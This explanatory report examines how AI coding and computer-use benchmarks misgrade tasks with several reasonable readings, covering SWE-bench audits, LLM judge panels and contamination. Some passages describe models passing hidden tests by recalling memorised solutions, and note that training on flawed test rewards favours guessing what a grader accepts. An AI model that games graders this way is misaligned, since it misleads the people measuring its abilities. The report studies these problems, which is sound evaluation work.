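# Scoring AI Agents Fairly When a Task Has Several Reasonable Readings

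## How a task comes to have several readings while its grader accepts one

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task with tools. It opens files, runs commands and uses the results to choose its next step. Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a grader, usually automatic, that marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. An agent's score is the share of tasks it passes. The grader is normally based on a reference solution, the result that the task's author treats as correct. In coding benchmarks, the grader is usually a set of tests that the agent never sees. These are small programs that run the agent's code and check its behaviour.

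This kind of grading is fair as long as the instruction has one meaning, but many instructions have several. Someone who asks for a summary of a file might want a paragraph or a line count. If the grader accepts only the line count, it marks the paragraph as a failure, and no one can tell from the score whether the agent lacked the skill or understood the request differently.

A *reading* is one way of understanding what a task requires. A reading is *defensible* if a competent person could adopt it, given what the agent knew and could find out for itself. A task is *underspecified* when neither its text nor its surroundings settle which result the author wants, and each unsettled point is an *information gap*.

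### From bug report to graded task

The best-documented case is SWE-bench, which Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built from the public records of software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. A user who finds a bug in a project opens an issue, a short report in ordinary language. A programmer who fixes the bug submits a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code, and often adds tests to show that the fix works. Once the project's maintainers accept the pull request, the record contains a problem, a solution and often a way to check the solution.

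Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that the maintainers had accepted, that resolved an issue, and that changed the project's test files. Then they ran each pull request's tests before and after applying the rest of the change. They threw out every candidate in which no test went from failing to passing, along with those that would not install or run, which left 2,294 tasks.

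In each task, the agent receives the text of the issue, 195 words on average, and the code as it stood before the fix. It submits a change, and the grader runs two sets of tests on it. The first set, tests that failed on the old code and passed on the reference solution, checks whether the agent fixed the reported problem. These are usually called FAIL_TO_PASS tests, as in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). The PASS_TO_PASS tests, which passed both before and after the original fix, check that the agent broke nothing else. The agent has to pass every test in both sets. In 60% of the tasks, only one test covers the reported problem, while a median of 51 others check the rest of the code.

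This procedure doesn't check whether a different correct fix would pass. Running the tests twice guarantees only that they reject the old code and accept the reference solution. Jimenez and colleagues wanted agents to be free to find solutions unlike the reference, but programmers wrote most of the tests to confirm one particular fix, as Aggarwal and Hu (2026) point out in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*.

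Tests can come to require details that the task leaves out in several ways. In scikit-learn-14520, for example, a user had noticed that a function ignores one of its settings. The programmers who took up the issue decided to phase out the setting, and they agreed on the wording of a warning message while discussing the pull request. The hidden test checks for that exact message. An agent sees neither the discussion nor the message, and OpenAI judged the task nearly impossible to solve.

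The pull request behind sympy-18199 fixed three separate issues, but the task's text describes only one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that models often fixed the described problem correctly but failed the tests for the other two. Software developers had already screened the task for vague issues and unfair tests before OpenAI included it in SWE-bench Verified, the 500-task subset of SWE-bench that it released in 2024.

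### A date widget that should stop crashing

The task django-16667, also from SWE-bench Verified, concerns a bug in Django, a Python toolkit for building websites. Django's SelectDateWidget shows a date as three menus and turns the submitted year, month and day back into a single value. In *SelectDateWidget can crash with OverflowError*, Slak reported that a visitor could crash a page by submitting the year 1234567821345678. Python cannot build a date from a number that large, so it raises an OverflowError, which the widget did not catch. Slak supplied the error trace, the line at fault and a page that reproduces the crash, but did not mention what the widget should return instead.

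For an impossible date such as 31 February, Python raises a different error, ValueError. The widget already caught that error and returned the submitted values joined by hyphens, with a zero for anything the visitor left blank. The obvious fix is to make the same handler catch OverflowError too. The original fix instead added a second handler that returns the fixed string "0-0-0". Debian's copy of the repaired file, *widgets.py*, contains both handlers. One of the hidden tests submits an oversized year and passes only if the widget returns exactly "0-0-0".

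| Fix | Returned for year 9223372036854775808, month 12, day 1 | Crash gone? | Hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing handler catches both errors | "9223372036854775808-12-1" | Yes | Fail |
| Only the oversized number becomes zero | "0-12-1" | Yes | Fail |
| Reference solution | "0-0-0" | Yes | Pass |

*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) examines fifteen coding systems' submissions for this task. Thirteen had widened the existing handler, and none of the fifteen passed.

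*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) prints a step-by-step record of a Claude Opus 4.8 run that shows how reasonable the failing route looks while the agent is working. The agent read the function, saw the handler and widened it. It then ran the widget's existing tests, repeated the request from Slak's report, saw that the page no longer crashed, and submitted the change, which the grader marked as a failure.

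Ma and colleagues don't consider this grade unfair. They see the returned string as evidence that the fix was wrong, because it repeats a number chosen by an attacker and the form will then try to parse it. Their view has some support, since the widget's pattern for reading a date back allows a year of four digits or a single zero, so "0-0-0" fits the pattern and the repeated number does not. But the same objection applies to behaviour that Django kept. Python raises a ValueError for the year 99999, so the repaired widget still repeats that year back to the form, and only a much longer number becomes "0-0-0". An agent reading the code before the fix could not have worked out that Django's maintainers would treat the two cases differently. Even an agent that preferred zeros would have had no reason to choose "0-0-0" over "0-12-1".

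Gerek and colleagues also had a language model explore the code as it stood before the fix and write a checklist of what a correct solution should do. On that checklist, nine of the thirteen widened handlers earned full marks, while the reference solution scored only 0.773 because it departs from the existing fallback. The checklist is not independent evidence, since a language model may share the habits of the agents it helps to judge. The scores still suggest that the existing code points to the reading that fails.

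### Missing, ambiguous and contradictory information

The gap in django-16667 is a missing value, because Slak's report doesn't specify what should be returned. In a simpler case from *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), a collection of tasks with deliberate gaps, the agent must count the "quick pit stops" in a racing database without being told how short a quick stop is. Missing values make up 42% of the benchmark's gaps.

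A gap is ambiguous when the text addresses the point but fits more than one result. In the full version of one task in *AM-Bench* (2026), the agent must count the lines of a file and submit the number. The ambiguous version asks only for a suitable summary of the file.

Contradictory information consists of requirements that cannot all be satisfied together. For example, one request in *HiL-Bench* is for statistics about schools in northern California, but the schools it names are in southern California. Contradictions account for 22% of the benchmark's gaps and ambiguity for 36%. The designers added these gaps deliberately, so the shares don't show how often each kind occurs in ordinary work.

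A vaguely worded task can still be clear from its context. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) distinguishes ambiguity, which is a property of language, from underspecification, which also depends on context. In its example, a user tells an agent to "handle" a request, which could mean paying it, rejecting it or just reporting it. If the user had earlier told the agent to pay everything overdue, the task would be clear even though "handle" is just as vague.

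For code, much of that context is in the files around the bug. Aggarwal and Hu therefore sort the details that a test requires into three groups: those that the issue states, those that convention or existing code settles, and those that remain open. A test may fairly require a standard error type that the issue never names, since a careful programmer who looked at the surrounding code would choose it anyway. The exact wording of a new error message is usually open, so an agent can't find it by searching. django-16667 is awkward because the surrounding code suggests an answer that the hidden test rejects.

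### Wrong fails and wrong passes

A *wrong fail* is a failing grade for a result that satisfies the task as written. The failing grade for the widened handler in django-16667 is an example, by the argument above. Wrong fails usually come from an *overspecified test*, which requires a detail the task leaves open. A *wrong pass* is a passing grade for a result that does not satisfy the task, and it usually comes from tests that check too little.

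Gerek and colleagues give an example of a wrong pass from another Django task, django-14122. A programmer can give a database table a default sort order, and Django was letting that order affect how a query groups its rows. The person who reported the issue wanted that to stop. One system's change stopped every sort order from affecting grouping, including those that a programmer asks for explicitly. The hidden test for the reported problem uses only a default order, so the change passed.

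Wrong passes may be common. Ma and colleagues wrote a formal specification, a precise mathematical statement of the required behaviour, for every task in SWE-bench Verified, and found that about a quarter of Claude Opus 4.8's passing changes violate the specification on some input. Some of those changes probably follow a defensible reading and differ from the reference solution on a point the issue left open. Ma and colleagues could see the reference solution and the hidden tests when they wrote the specifications, and their specification for django-16667 requires "0-0-0" exactly.

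Wrong fails lower scores and wrong passes raise them, but the two need not cancel out, because they affect different tasks and different agents. Fixing one kind of error can also cause the other, since loosening a test to accept a correct solution can let it accept an incorrect one as well.

### What depends on the scores

Scores on SWE-bench Verified became standard in announcements of new models, and customers and developers use them to compare models. By early 2026 the leading scores were around 80%, so the best models differed mostly on tasks that many of them failed. OpenAI audited 138 such tasks and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of more than half. It then stopped reporting its own models' scores on the benchmark. Researchers still use the benchmark to study grading because it has so many recorded attempts.

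Passing an overspecified test can be more worrying than failing it, because the agent may have seen the answer in training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one of them, django-14725, the tests check for a new parameter with a particular name that the issue does not require. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from Django's release notes. On such a task, the benchmark rewards that memory and gives no credit to an agent that reasons well from the issue alone.

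Flawed grades also affect the systems that developers tune on them. Gerek and colleagues adjusted the instructions for their checklist-writing model using SWE-bench's pass and fail labels, and they acknowledge that this can reproduce the distinctions drawn by imperfect tests. The same risk applies to an agent trained with test results as its reward. If only the reference solution's arbitrary choice earns the reward, training favours guessing which choice the grader accepts over doing what the user asked.

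These grading errors can also affect safety decisions. OpenAI has used SWE-bench as one of several measures of how much a model can do on its own, as part of its Preparedness Framework for tracking dangerous capabilities. In 2024 OpenAI concluded that the original benchmark systematically underestimated what models could do. An underestimate is a nuisance for customers, but it is more serious in safety decisions because it could leave a model without the safeguards it needs.

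Benchmark builders can respond in three broad ways. They can repair the task, which for django-16667 might mean adding a sentence on what the widget should return, or loosening the test so that it accepts other harmless return values. They can leave the issue as vague as Slak wrote it and credit several readings, so that the repeated date and "0-0-0" both count. Or they can let the agent ask questions. SWE-bench gives the agent nobody to ask, whereas a programmer who picked up the same report at work could have asked Slak what the widget should return when the number is too big.

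## How to decide whether a reading is defensible

Informed people disagree about whether the widened handler in django-16667 deserved to fail. An auditor who reviews hundreds of tasks needs a rule for settling such cases, and researchers and AI companies have proposed several. Under each rule, the auditor imagines competent people doing the task, but different rules can lead to opposite verdicts on the same test.

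### Every fix, most developers or two experts

The strictest rule is that every reasonable correct fix must pass. Aggarwal and Hu have the auditor imagine competent developers who work on the project and have read the task, but haven't seen the tests or the original fix. If the tests would reject a correct fix written by any of these developers, the task is faulty. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), which describes an audit of the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, has a similar rule that the grader should accept any solution that satisfies the task as written and reject invalid ones.

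The requirement that tests accept every reasonable fix needs a limit on what counts as reasonable, or an auditor could fault any task by inventing a bizarre solution. Aggarwal and Hu count a fix only if a competent developer could plausibly write it from the task description and it works for closely related inputs, not just the reported case. The auditor must fault a test that rejects such a fix, even if most developers would have chosen the fix it accepts.

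OpenAI was slightly more lenient when it hired developers to screen SWE-bench in 2024. Its *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* set out a 0-to-3 scale for how well a task's tests cover correct solutions. A task could stay in the benchmark if its tests might miss "some unusual solutions", but not if they might miss "perfectly reasonable" ones. The developers had to decide for themselves how to classify reasonable but uncommon solutions.

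Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) use a majority standard in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*. They built an auditing agent, Auto Benchmark Audit, and ran it on 168 benchmarks. The agent imagines giving the task description, without the tests, to five competent developers. If most would write solutions that the tests reject, it counts the task as faulty.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, proposes that two experts in the field, working independently, should agree on whether a result passes. This standard works only if the experts judge from the task description. If they could see the hidden tests for django-16667, they would agree that the widened handler fails, even if the tests were unfair. Anthropic therefore adds that the description should make clear everything the grader checks. In its example, a Terminal-Bench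 task requires the agent to write a script but doesn't specify where to save it, and the tests check only one location.

### Where the standards disagree

django-16667 is faulty by all three standards. The tests reject a reasonable fix, most of the coding systems that attempted the task wrote that fix, and the experts are divided, since Aggarwal and Hu list the task as overspecified while Ma and colleagues defend the grade.

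Suppose that 90% of competent developers would make the choice a test expects, and the other 10% would make a different but reasonable one. The task is faulty by the every-fix standard but almost certainly sound by the majority standard, because the chance that three or more of five randomly chosen developers would fail is below 1%. (The chance that at least one would fail is 41%.) The result under expert agreement depends on which two experts examine the uncommon solution. Both might accept it, which would show that the test is too strict, or one might share the test author's assumption and reject it.

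Wang and colleagues' rubric is less clear-cut than its five-developer test suggests. It also treats a task as faulty if two competent developers could reasonably disagree about what it requires and the tests accept only one answer. Faults can be major or minor, and the minor ones include gaps that some developers would fill as the test requires and others would not. An auditor who followed these criteria might record a minor fault in the 90% case.

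The every-fix standard best fits the definition of a defensible reading, since an uncommon reading can still be competent. It is also the fairest to an agent that chooses an uncommon reading. The majority standard is more useful for setting priorities. A test that rejects nine in ten correct solutions distorts scores much more than one that rejects one in ten, so maintainers with limited time should start with it.

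How auditors combine their votes also matters. For its 2024 screening, OpenAI had three developers label each of 1,699 tasks and kept the most severe label, so one objection was enough to remove a task. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI acknowledged that the process was probably overzealous. Aggarwal and Hu, by contrast, required both of their judges to object.

### The Spec-Test Coverage Gap

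Those judges are language models. Aggarwal and Hu have them apply the every-fix standard by rating each task from 1 to 4, a score they call the Spec-Test Coverage Gap. The examples below are theirs.

| Score | What the tests require | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1: directly specified | What the issue describes, almost word for word | Clearing a queue leaves items behind. The test clears a queue and checks that it is empty. |
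| 2: reasonably specified | Only what a careful reader would infer | A function rounds 2.5 to 2 instead of 3. The test also checks that −2.5 becomes −3. |
| 3: mildly overspecified | One of several valid visible results | An unknown file format should give a clear error. The test demands one exact message. |
| 4: significantly overspecified | A particular way of writing the fix | Saving a user whose name contains an emoji crashes. The test bypasses saving, calls an internal function and expects a question mark in place of the emoji. |

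Scores of 3 and 4 mean that at least one reasonable, correct fix would fail the tests. The score depends on the most overspecified check in the tests for the reported problem, so one overspecified check is enough to make a task faulty. The judges ignore the tests that confirm the rest of the code still works.

Aggarwal and Hu give a judge the task description and the test code. They withhold the original fix, partly so that the judge won't treat it as the only right answer, and the rest of the project's code. The judge lists everything the tests require and picks out the details that the description leaves open. For each of these, it must describe a reasonable fix that would fail the tests, or explain why there is none. This makes a verdict easier to check, because a maintainer can decide whether the proposed fix is correct.

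The two judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, come from different companies and follow the same instructions. The task's score is the lower of their two scores, so the panel flags a task only when both judges give it a 3 or 4. If the scores differ by two points or more, Aggarwal and Hu also mark the task as uncertain. Judging every task in the study cost $94.

### Testing the judges on known cases

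To measure accuracy, Aggarwal and Hu assembled 344 tasks whose correct verdicts were already known, drawing them from earlier human reviews and agents' results.

Of these, 187 were known to be overspecified. OpenAI had left 112 of them out of SWE-bench Verified, and all three of its reviewers had found the issue clear but thought the tests might reject valid solutions. The other 75 were original versions of tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark of longer coding tasks, that other researchers later repaired because the tests were too narrow.

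The remaining 157, all from SWE-bench Verified, were the tasks known to be fine. For each one, OpenAI's three reviewers had approved the tests, and at least 90% of the top 30 coding systems on the public leaderboard had passed. Aggarwal and Hu also required the passing solutions to differ substantially from one another, which excluded tasks that agents pass only by writing the same fix.

They developed the judges' instructions on 138 of these tasks, then scored the other 206 once without changing the instructions further. Of these 206, the panel flagged 100 of the 112 overspecified tasks, a *recall* of 89%, and wrongly flagged 4 of the 94 fine ones, or 4%. Recall was 97% for the tasks OpenAI had excluded but only 78% for those from SWE-bench Pro. Task descriptions in SWE-bench Pro are longer and state more names and messages, so more of what a test checks appears to be specified.

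GPT-6.1 Sol alone had a recall of 94% but also flagged 18% of the fine tasks. It flagged every task that Claude Opus 5.5 flagged, plus 18 others, so the panel's verdicts on these 206 tasks were the same as Claude's.

The two judges agreed on 91% of the tasks. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

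A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Given how often each judge flagged tasks, the judges would agree on about 50% of tasks by chance, so kappa is (0.91 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.82.

The four wrong flags are real examples of the 90% case. In each, both judges identified a choice the description leaves open, such as the order of a list or the exact wording of an error message. Nearly all the top systems pass these tasks anyway, because they make the choice the tests expect. Aggarwal and Hu labelled the tasks fine partly for that reason, which amounts to a majority standard. But they told the judges to apply the every-fix standard, and by that standard some of the four flags may be correct.

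### How much of each benchmark the panel flags

The panel flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%) and 258 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro (35%). The SWE-bench Pro figure drops to 31% without the 75 tasks already known to be faulty. Flagged tasks also received the worst score, 4, more often in SWE-bench Pro (115 of 258, or 45%) than in SWE-bench Verified (39 of 117, or 33%).

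Auto Benchmark Audit, which ran on an older model, found fewer faults. Wang and colleagues report faults in 57 SWE-bench Verified tasks, only 21 of them major, and in 227 SWE-bench Pro tasks, 85 of them major. Those totals cover every kind of fault, including unclear instructions and broken software environments, whereas Aggarwal and Hu looked for only one kind. The more lenient standard probably explains part of the difference, but the audits also used different models and gave them different material, so it is unclear how much.

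Agents' results are consistent with the panel's flags. On average, 31% of the top 30 systems solve a flagged task in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 88% for the other tasks. Flagged tasks tend to be harder, but the gap remains when Aggarwal and Hu compare tasks of similar difficulty. Among tasks that OpenAI's reviewers expected to take under 15 minutes, the averages are 41% for flagged tasks and 93% for the others. The panel flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 systems solved, which fits Anthropic's advice that a task no strong model passes is more likely to be broken than too hard. Low pass rates don't show that the failed solutions were correct. Aggarwal and Hu tested that separately by regrading those solutions under loosened tests.

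The prevalence figures are less certain than the validation results suggest, because the validation tasks were clear cases. Earlier reviewers had agreed on the faulty ones, and neither reviewers nor agents had found problems with the fine ones. Whole benchmarks contain many borderline tasks, and the judges agree less often there. Kappa falls to 0.61 on SWE-bench Verified, where 87 of the 500 tasks were flagged by only one judge, and to 0.62 on SWE-bench Pro.

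A standard correction shows how much the error rates matter:

true share = (flagged share − false-flag rate) / (recall − false-flag rate)

With the validation figures, this gives about 22% for SWE-bench Verified, close to the panel's 23%, because missed faults and false flags nearly cancel out. But the false-flag rate is based on only 94 fine tasks, and its 95% confidence interval extends to 10%. At that rate, the true share would be about 17%. Both rates could be worse on borderline tasks, where nobody has measured them. The correction isn't possible for SWE-bench Pro, because Aggarwal and Hu had no tasks from it that they could confidently call fine.

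The judges also can't see the project's code, although the agents can. A judge may therefore flag a test for requiring an unstated detail that any developer would have copied from a neighbouring function, or miss a real fault by assuming a convention that the project doesn't follow. OpenAI gave its investigating agents the code when it audited SWE-bench Pro in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, this access helps the agents tell real underspecification from gaps that nearby code resolves. Aggarwal and Hu did not test how seeing the code would affect their judges.

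They did test other changes on the 138 development tasks. Running the same instructions again changed 6 of the panel's verdicts. Showing the judges the original fix changed 5, though the two judges agreed more (kappa rose from 0.78 to 0.87). Replacing the detailed instructions with a single paragraph lowered recall from 81% to 72%, with most of the loss on SWE-bench Pro tasks. The panel's verdicts are therefore fairly stable, but the judges could still be repeating the same mistakes on every run.

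### Right flag, wrong reason

An auditor can flag a faulty task without finding what is wrong with it. Park (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?*, measured this effect with Task Verification Bench, a collection of faults that benchmark authors acknowledged when they released corrected versions. The auditing agent receives only the original task. Recall is up to 54 percentage points higher when any flag on a faulty task counts as a detection than when the agent must identify the acknowledged fault. Under the stricter rule, GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's coding tool Codex found 35% to 60% of the faults, depending on the benchmark.

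The 89% recall that Aggarwal and Hu report counts any flag. Their judges name the test lines they object to, but the validation doesn't check these against the lines that earlier reviewers complained about. The resulting overstatement of recall is probably well below 54 points, because the judges look for only one kind of fault and are less likely to be right by accident. Even so, a maintainer who uses the judges' explanations to repair a test should expect some to point to the wrong requirement.

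After the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 repaired a batch of tasks, Wang and colleagues compared the repairs with the faults Auto Benchmark Audit had found independently. The auditor had identified 14 of the 21 repaired faults exactly and another 3 in part. Human reviewers also checked 56 of the major faults it reported across 12 benchmarks. They fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%.

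In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), Tu, Wang and colleagues pooled the findings of five models on 50 bioinformatics tasks. The pooled findings matched 83.3% of the faults that human experts had corrected, while Claude Opus 4.6 alone matched 54.2% with the same auditing system. Pooling raises recall because each model can add faults the others missed, whereas the panel that Aggarwal and Hu use gives up some recall to avoid false flags.

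Tu and colleagues warn that a finding with no match among the experts' corrections isn't necessarily wrong, because the experts may have missed the fault. Their auditor found 12 faults in another scientific benchmark that had already been through several rounds of human review, and the benchmark's developers confirmed all 12. In one task, the instructions called for a list of drugs in SMILES, a text notation for molecules, but the grader searched the list for the drug name "Foscarnet", which no reading of the instructions would lead an agent to write.

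Auditing tools with different aims may flag largely different tasks. *PAIChecker* (2026) checks for mismatches between an issue and the pull request behind it, while an earlier tool, SPICE, applies the criteria from OpenAI's 2024 screening. Of 644 tasks that both tools examined, PAIChecker flagged 281 and SPICE flagged 143, with only 78 in common. If the tools had flagged tasks independently, the expected overlap would be about 62. A flag from one tool is therefore only weak evidence that the other would flag the same task, and a task that one tool does not flag may still be faulty.

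Automatic auditors can also be biased for or against the agent. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Hu, Shukla and Huang had models decide whether the agent or the task was to blame for a failed attempt. The weaker models blamed the task too often and built plausible defences of the agent. Park found the opposite with GPT-5.4. Once it could run the tests itself, it blamed its own code for failures that the benchmark had caused. The judges that Aggarwal and Hu use never see an agent's attempt, so they have no solution to defend or blame. But their instructions tell them to look for a reasonable fix that would fail, and a model that is good at building defences may find one too easily.

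### How often human experts agree

The expert-agreement standard assumes that competent people usually reach the same verdict. In the study by Hu and colleagues, human reviewers of failed coding attempts agreed with a kappa of 0.929, and the best automatic judge reached 0.833. Another version of the study, also titled *Verifying the Verifiers*, reports a human kappa above 0.84 for 158 cases from two benchmarks.

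Agreement was lower in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that operate websites and desktop software. Two groups of people independently reviewed 104 recorded failures and decided whether the agent, the grader or the task was at fault. Kappa was 0.59 between the two groups and 0.19 to 0.32 between people and language models. The cases were harder than usual because Dong and colleagues deliberately included every failure on which their two language models had disagreed about the verdict or its cause.

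Reviewers differed widely on those cases, with one of the models judging 7.7% of the failing grades to be wrong and one of the human groups judging 20.2% to be wrong. The models' verdicts also depended on the screenshots. When Dong and colleagues removed them from the full set of 150 recorded failures, each model changed 12 or 13 of its verdicts. One model then recognised 8 correct results that had been graded as failures, down from 14, and the other recognised 6, down from 10. An auditor who sees less than the agent saw may therefore side with the grader only because the evidence for the agent is missing.

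## What audits found when they re-examined failures

In 2025 and 2026, several groups of researchers re-examined failures that agents had recorded on well-known benchmarks to check whether the agents deserved them. The error rates they published range from 15% to 59%. Much of that spread arises because some groups counted tasks while others counted single runs, and some looked only at tasks that a strong agent had already failed.

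### SWE-bench Verified: 59% of the sample, 16% of the benchmark

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks, so it audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team re-checked the faults they reported.

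The engineers found serious faults in 82 of these 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks (35.5% of the sample), the tests were too narrow and enforced a particular way of writing the fix. In 26 (18.8%), the tests were too wide and checked for behaviour not mentioned in the description. The remaining 7 (5.1%) had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 struggled with. Measured against all 500 tasks, 82 faulty ones make up 16.4%. The engineers did not review the other 362, and some of those probably have faults too, since an agent can pass an overspecified test by happening to make the choice it demands. The 16.4% is therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate for the whole benchmark. (The Spec-Test Coverage Gap judges, who rated all 500 tasks, flagged 23%.)

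OpenAI's example of a narrow test is pylint-4551. The Python tool pylint includes a program called pyreverse, which draws diagrams of a program's classes. A user filed an issue saying that pyreverse ignores type hints, the notes in which programmers state what kind of value a variable holds. The original fix added a helper function called get_annotation, which the hidden tests import by name even though the issue never mentions it. If an agent writes the same logic under another name, Python raises an import error and cannot load the test file, so the agent fails before any test checks a diagram.

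The tests for sympy-18199 are too wide because the task description covers only one of the three issues that the original fix addressed. The description asks for one missing solution to an equation about remainders, but the fix also made the function work for divisors that are not prime. Wang and colleagues report that their auditing agent independently flagged both this task and pylint-4551 as having major faults.

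### Why the share grows as agents improve

A stronger agent would have produced an even higher figure than 59.4%. Suppose that a share f of a benchmark's tasks has faults that make every agent fail, and that an agent solves a share c of the sound tasks. The share of its failures that come from faulty tasks is then:

f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − c))

With f at 16.4%, faulty tasks account for about 20% of failures for an agent that solves 20% of the sound tasks, and 66% for an agent that solves 90% of them on the same benchmark. The formula is a simplification, because agents do pass some faulty tasks. But it explains why auditors find so many faults once a benchmark is nearly solved, and why a high rate of faults among failures doesn't mean that most of the benchmark is unsound.

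The faulty tasks also help explain the slowdown. An agent that solved every sound task and failed all 82 faulty ones would score 83.6%, not far above the 80.9% the leading model had reached.

### SWE-bench Pro: two reviews of the same 286 tasks

When OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark from the company Scale AI. Models improved quickly there too, and the best pass rate on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro. It applied an automatic filter to the instructions, tests and models' attempts, which flagged 286 tasks (39%) as possibly faulty.

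Two separate reviews of the flagged tasks followed. In one, AI agents running in Codex investigated each task several times and could read the project's files and run its tests. A researcher made the final decision after reading their summaries. This review found 200 faulty tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five experienced software engineers examined each task, forming a judgement from the description, the tests and the reference solution before consulting the automatic analysis. They found 249 faulty tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are faulty.

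The two reviews differed most over tests that check too little, which let incorrect solutions pass. The engineers named this as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, while the agents' review put it at 4.1%, or about 30. Without those tasks, the engineers' total falls to roughly 180 and the agents' to roughly 170, so the reviews nearly agree on how many tasks have other faults, most of which can cause a correct solution to fail. The subtraction is approximate because a task can have several faults, and the engineers were more likely than the agents to report more than one. Access to the project may also have made the agents more lenient.

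Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag, so both could have missed faults there. "Not broken" was not the engineers' most common label for any flagged task. Either the filter was accurate or its analysis influenced some of the engineers, who could consult it after their first judgement.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. The July audit found problems in 30% of all SWE-bench Pro tasks, compared with 16% of all tasks in the benchmark audited in February. The February audit's 59% figure is not a share of all tasks, so comparing it directly with July's 30% could make SWE-bench Pro seem the sounder benchmark. Excluding tests that check too little lowers the SWE-bench Pro share to about 24%, which is still above 16%, though the two audits chose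 their tasks differently and are not strictly comparable.

OpenAI also changed its terminology between the audits, from "wide tests" in February to "underspecified prompts" in July. Both terms refer to a mismatch between the description and the test, which a maintainer can fix by changing either one.

### Memory as a way past unstated requirements

If a test requires a detail that an agent cannot work out, the agent can pass only by guessing or remembering it. Suppose a new function could have any of five equally natural names and the tests accept only one. An agent that has never seen the original fix passes one time in five, while an agent that remembers the name passes every time. If the task description states the name, remembering it no longer helps. Overspecified tests therefore increase the advantage of models that saw the benchmark's solutions during training, a problem known as contamination.

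GPT-5.2's attempt at django-14725 is an example of this. The task didn't mention the edit_only parameter, but the model recalled it in its written reasoning: "There is also edit_only parameter maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2." Django did add the parameter in version 4.1. The model reasoned that its copy of the code might predate the change, decided to add the parameter, and noted that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

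GPT-5.2 solved 31 nearly impossible tasks, which make up 6.2% of SWE-bench Verified. The leading score had risen by about that much in total over the previous six months. OpenAI does not show that memorization caused the rise, and the model may have guessed some of the details. But a gap of a few points between two models could reflect what was in each one's training data.

OpenAI also looked for contamination directly. For every task in SWE-bench Verified, it gave GPT-5 the description, the original fix and the tests, and had it question three other models for up to 15 turns to find out what they remembered. Another model rated how much task-specific information each answer contained. When the rating was "strong", OpenAI also checked that GPT-5's questions had not revealed too much. People reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

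All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 produced the exact code change after being given part of one sentence from a description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment word for word from the code that another fix had changed. Gemini 3 Flash was given only a task's identifier and returned details of its description and fix, including a new pattern for checking usernames. These answers came from persistent, deliberate questioning, so they don't show how often a model draws on such memories while it works. The reasoning about edit_only is better evidence on that point, but it comes from a single task.

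The same procedure found fewer and milder cases in SWE-bench Pro, where no model reproduced a complete fix. If the roughly 170 to 180 tasks that reviewers judged faulty for reasons other than weak tests could not be passed fairly, an agent that solved all the others would score 75% to 77%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least 26 of those faulty tasks. It may have remembered some solutions and guessed others correctly by luck. The reviewers may also have been too strict, and a capable agent may be able to work out some of the details they considered impossible to infer.

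### Failed runs on websites and desktops

Graders for agents that operate websites and desktop software usually inspect the final state of the machine or compare the agent's answer with a stored one. Dong and colleagues audited 150 publicly available runs that had been graded as failures on five benchmarks of this kind. They gave priority to the human verdicts for the 104 runs that people reviewed, and used the verdict on which their two language models agreed for the other 46.

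Auditors who re-examined 150 failing grades concluded that 23 (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 runs (10.7%) the grader had rejected a correct result, and in 7 (4.7%) the task was impossible to complete as released. Another 5 runs lacked enough evidence for a verdict.

| Benchmark | Setting | Failed runs audited | Correct result rejected | Task broken | Failing grades that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
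| WebArena | Websites | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| AssistantBench | Searches of the live web | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
| OSWorld | Desktop applications | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| VisualWebArena | Websites, with visual tasks | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | Business software | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

WebArena and AssistantBench have the same error rate for different reasons. WebArena's grader compares text, and in one task it failed an agent that had correctly listed the five posts recommending a single book. On AssistantBench, agents ran into CAPTCHAs, which websites use to block automated visitors, and search engines that no longer worked. One OSWorld task was to report the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery. The auditors found no wrong fails on WorkArena, possibly because its grader checks specific database fields, where a correct result can take fewer forms.

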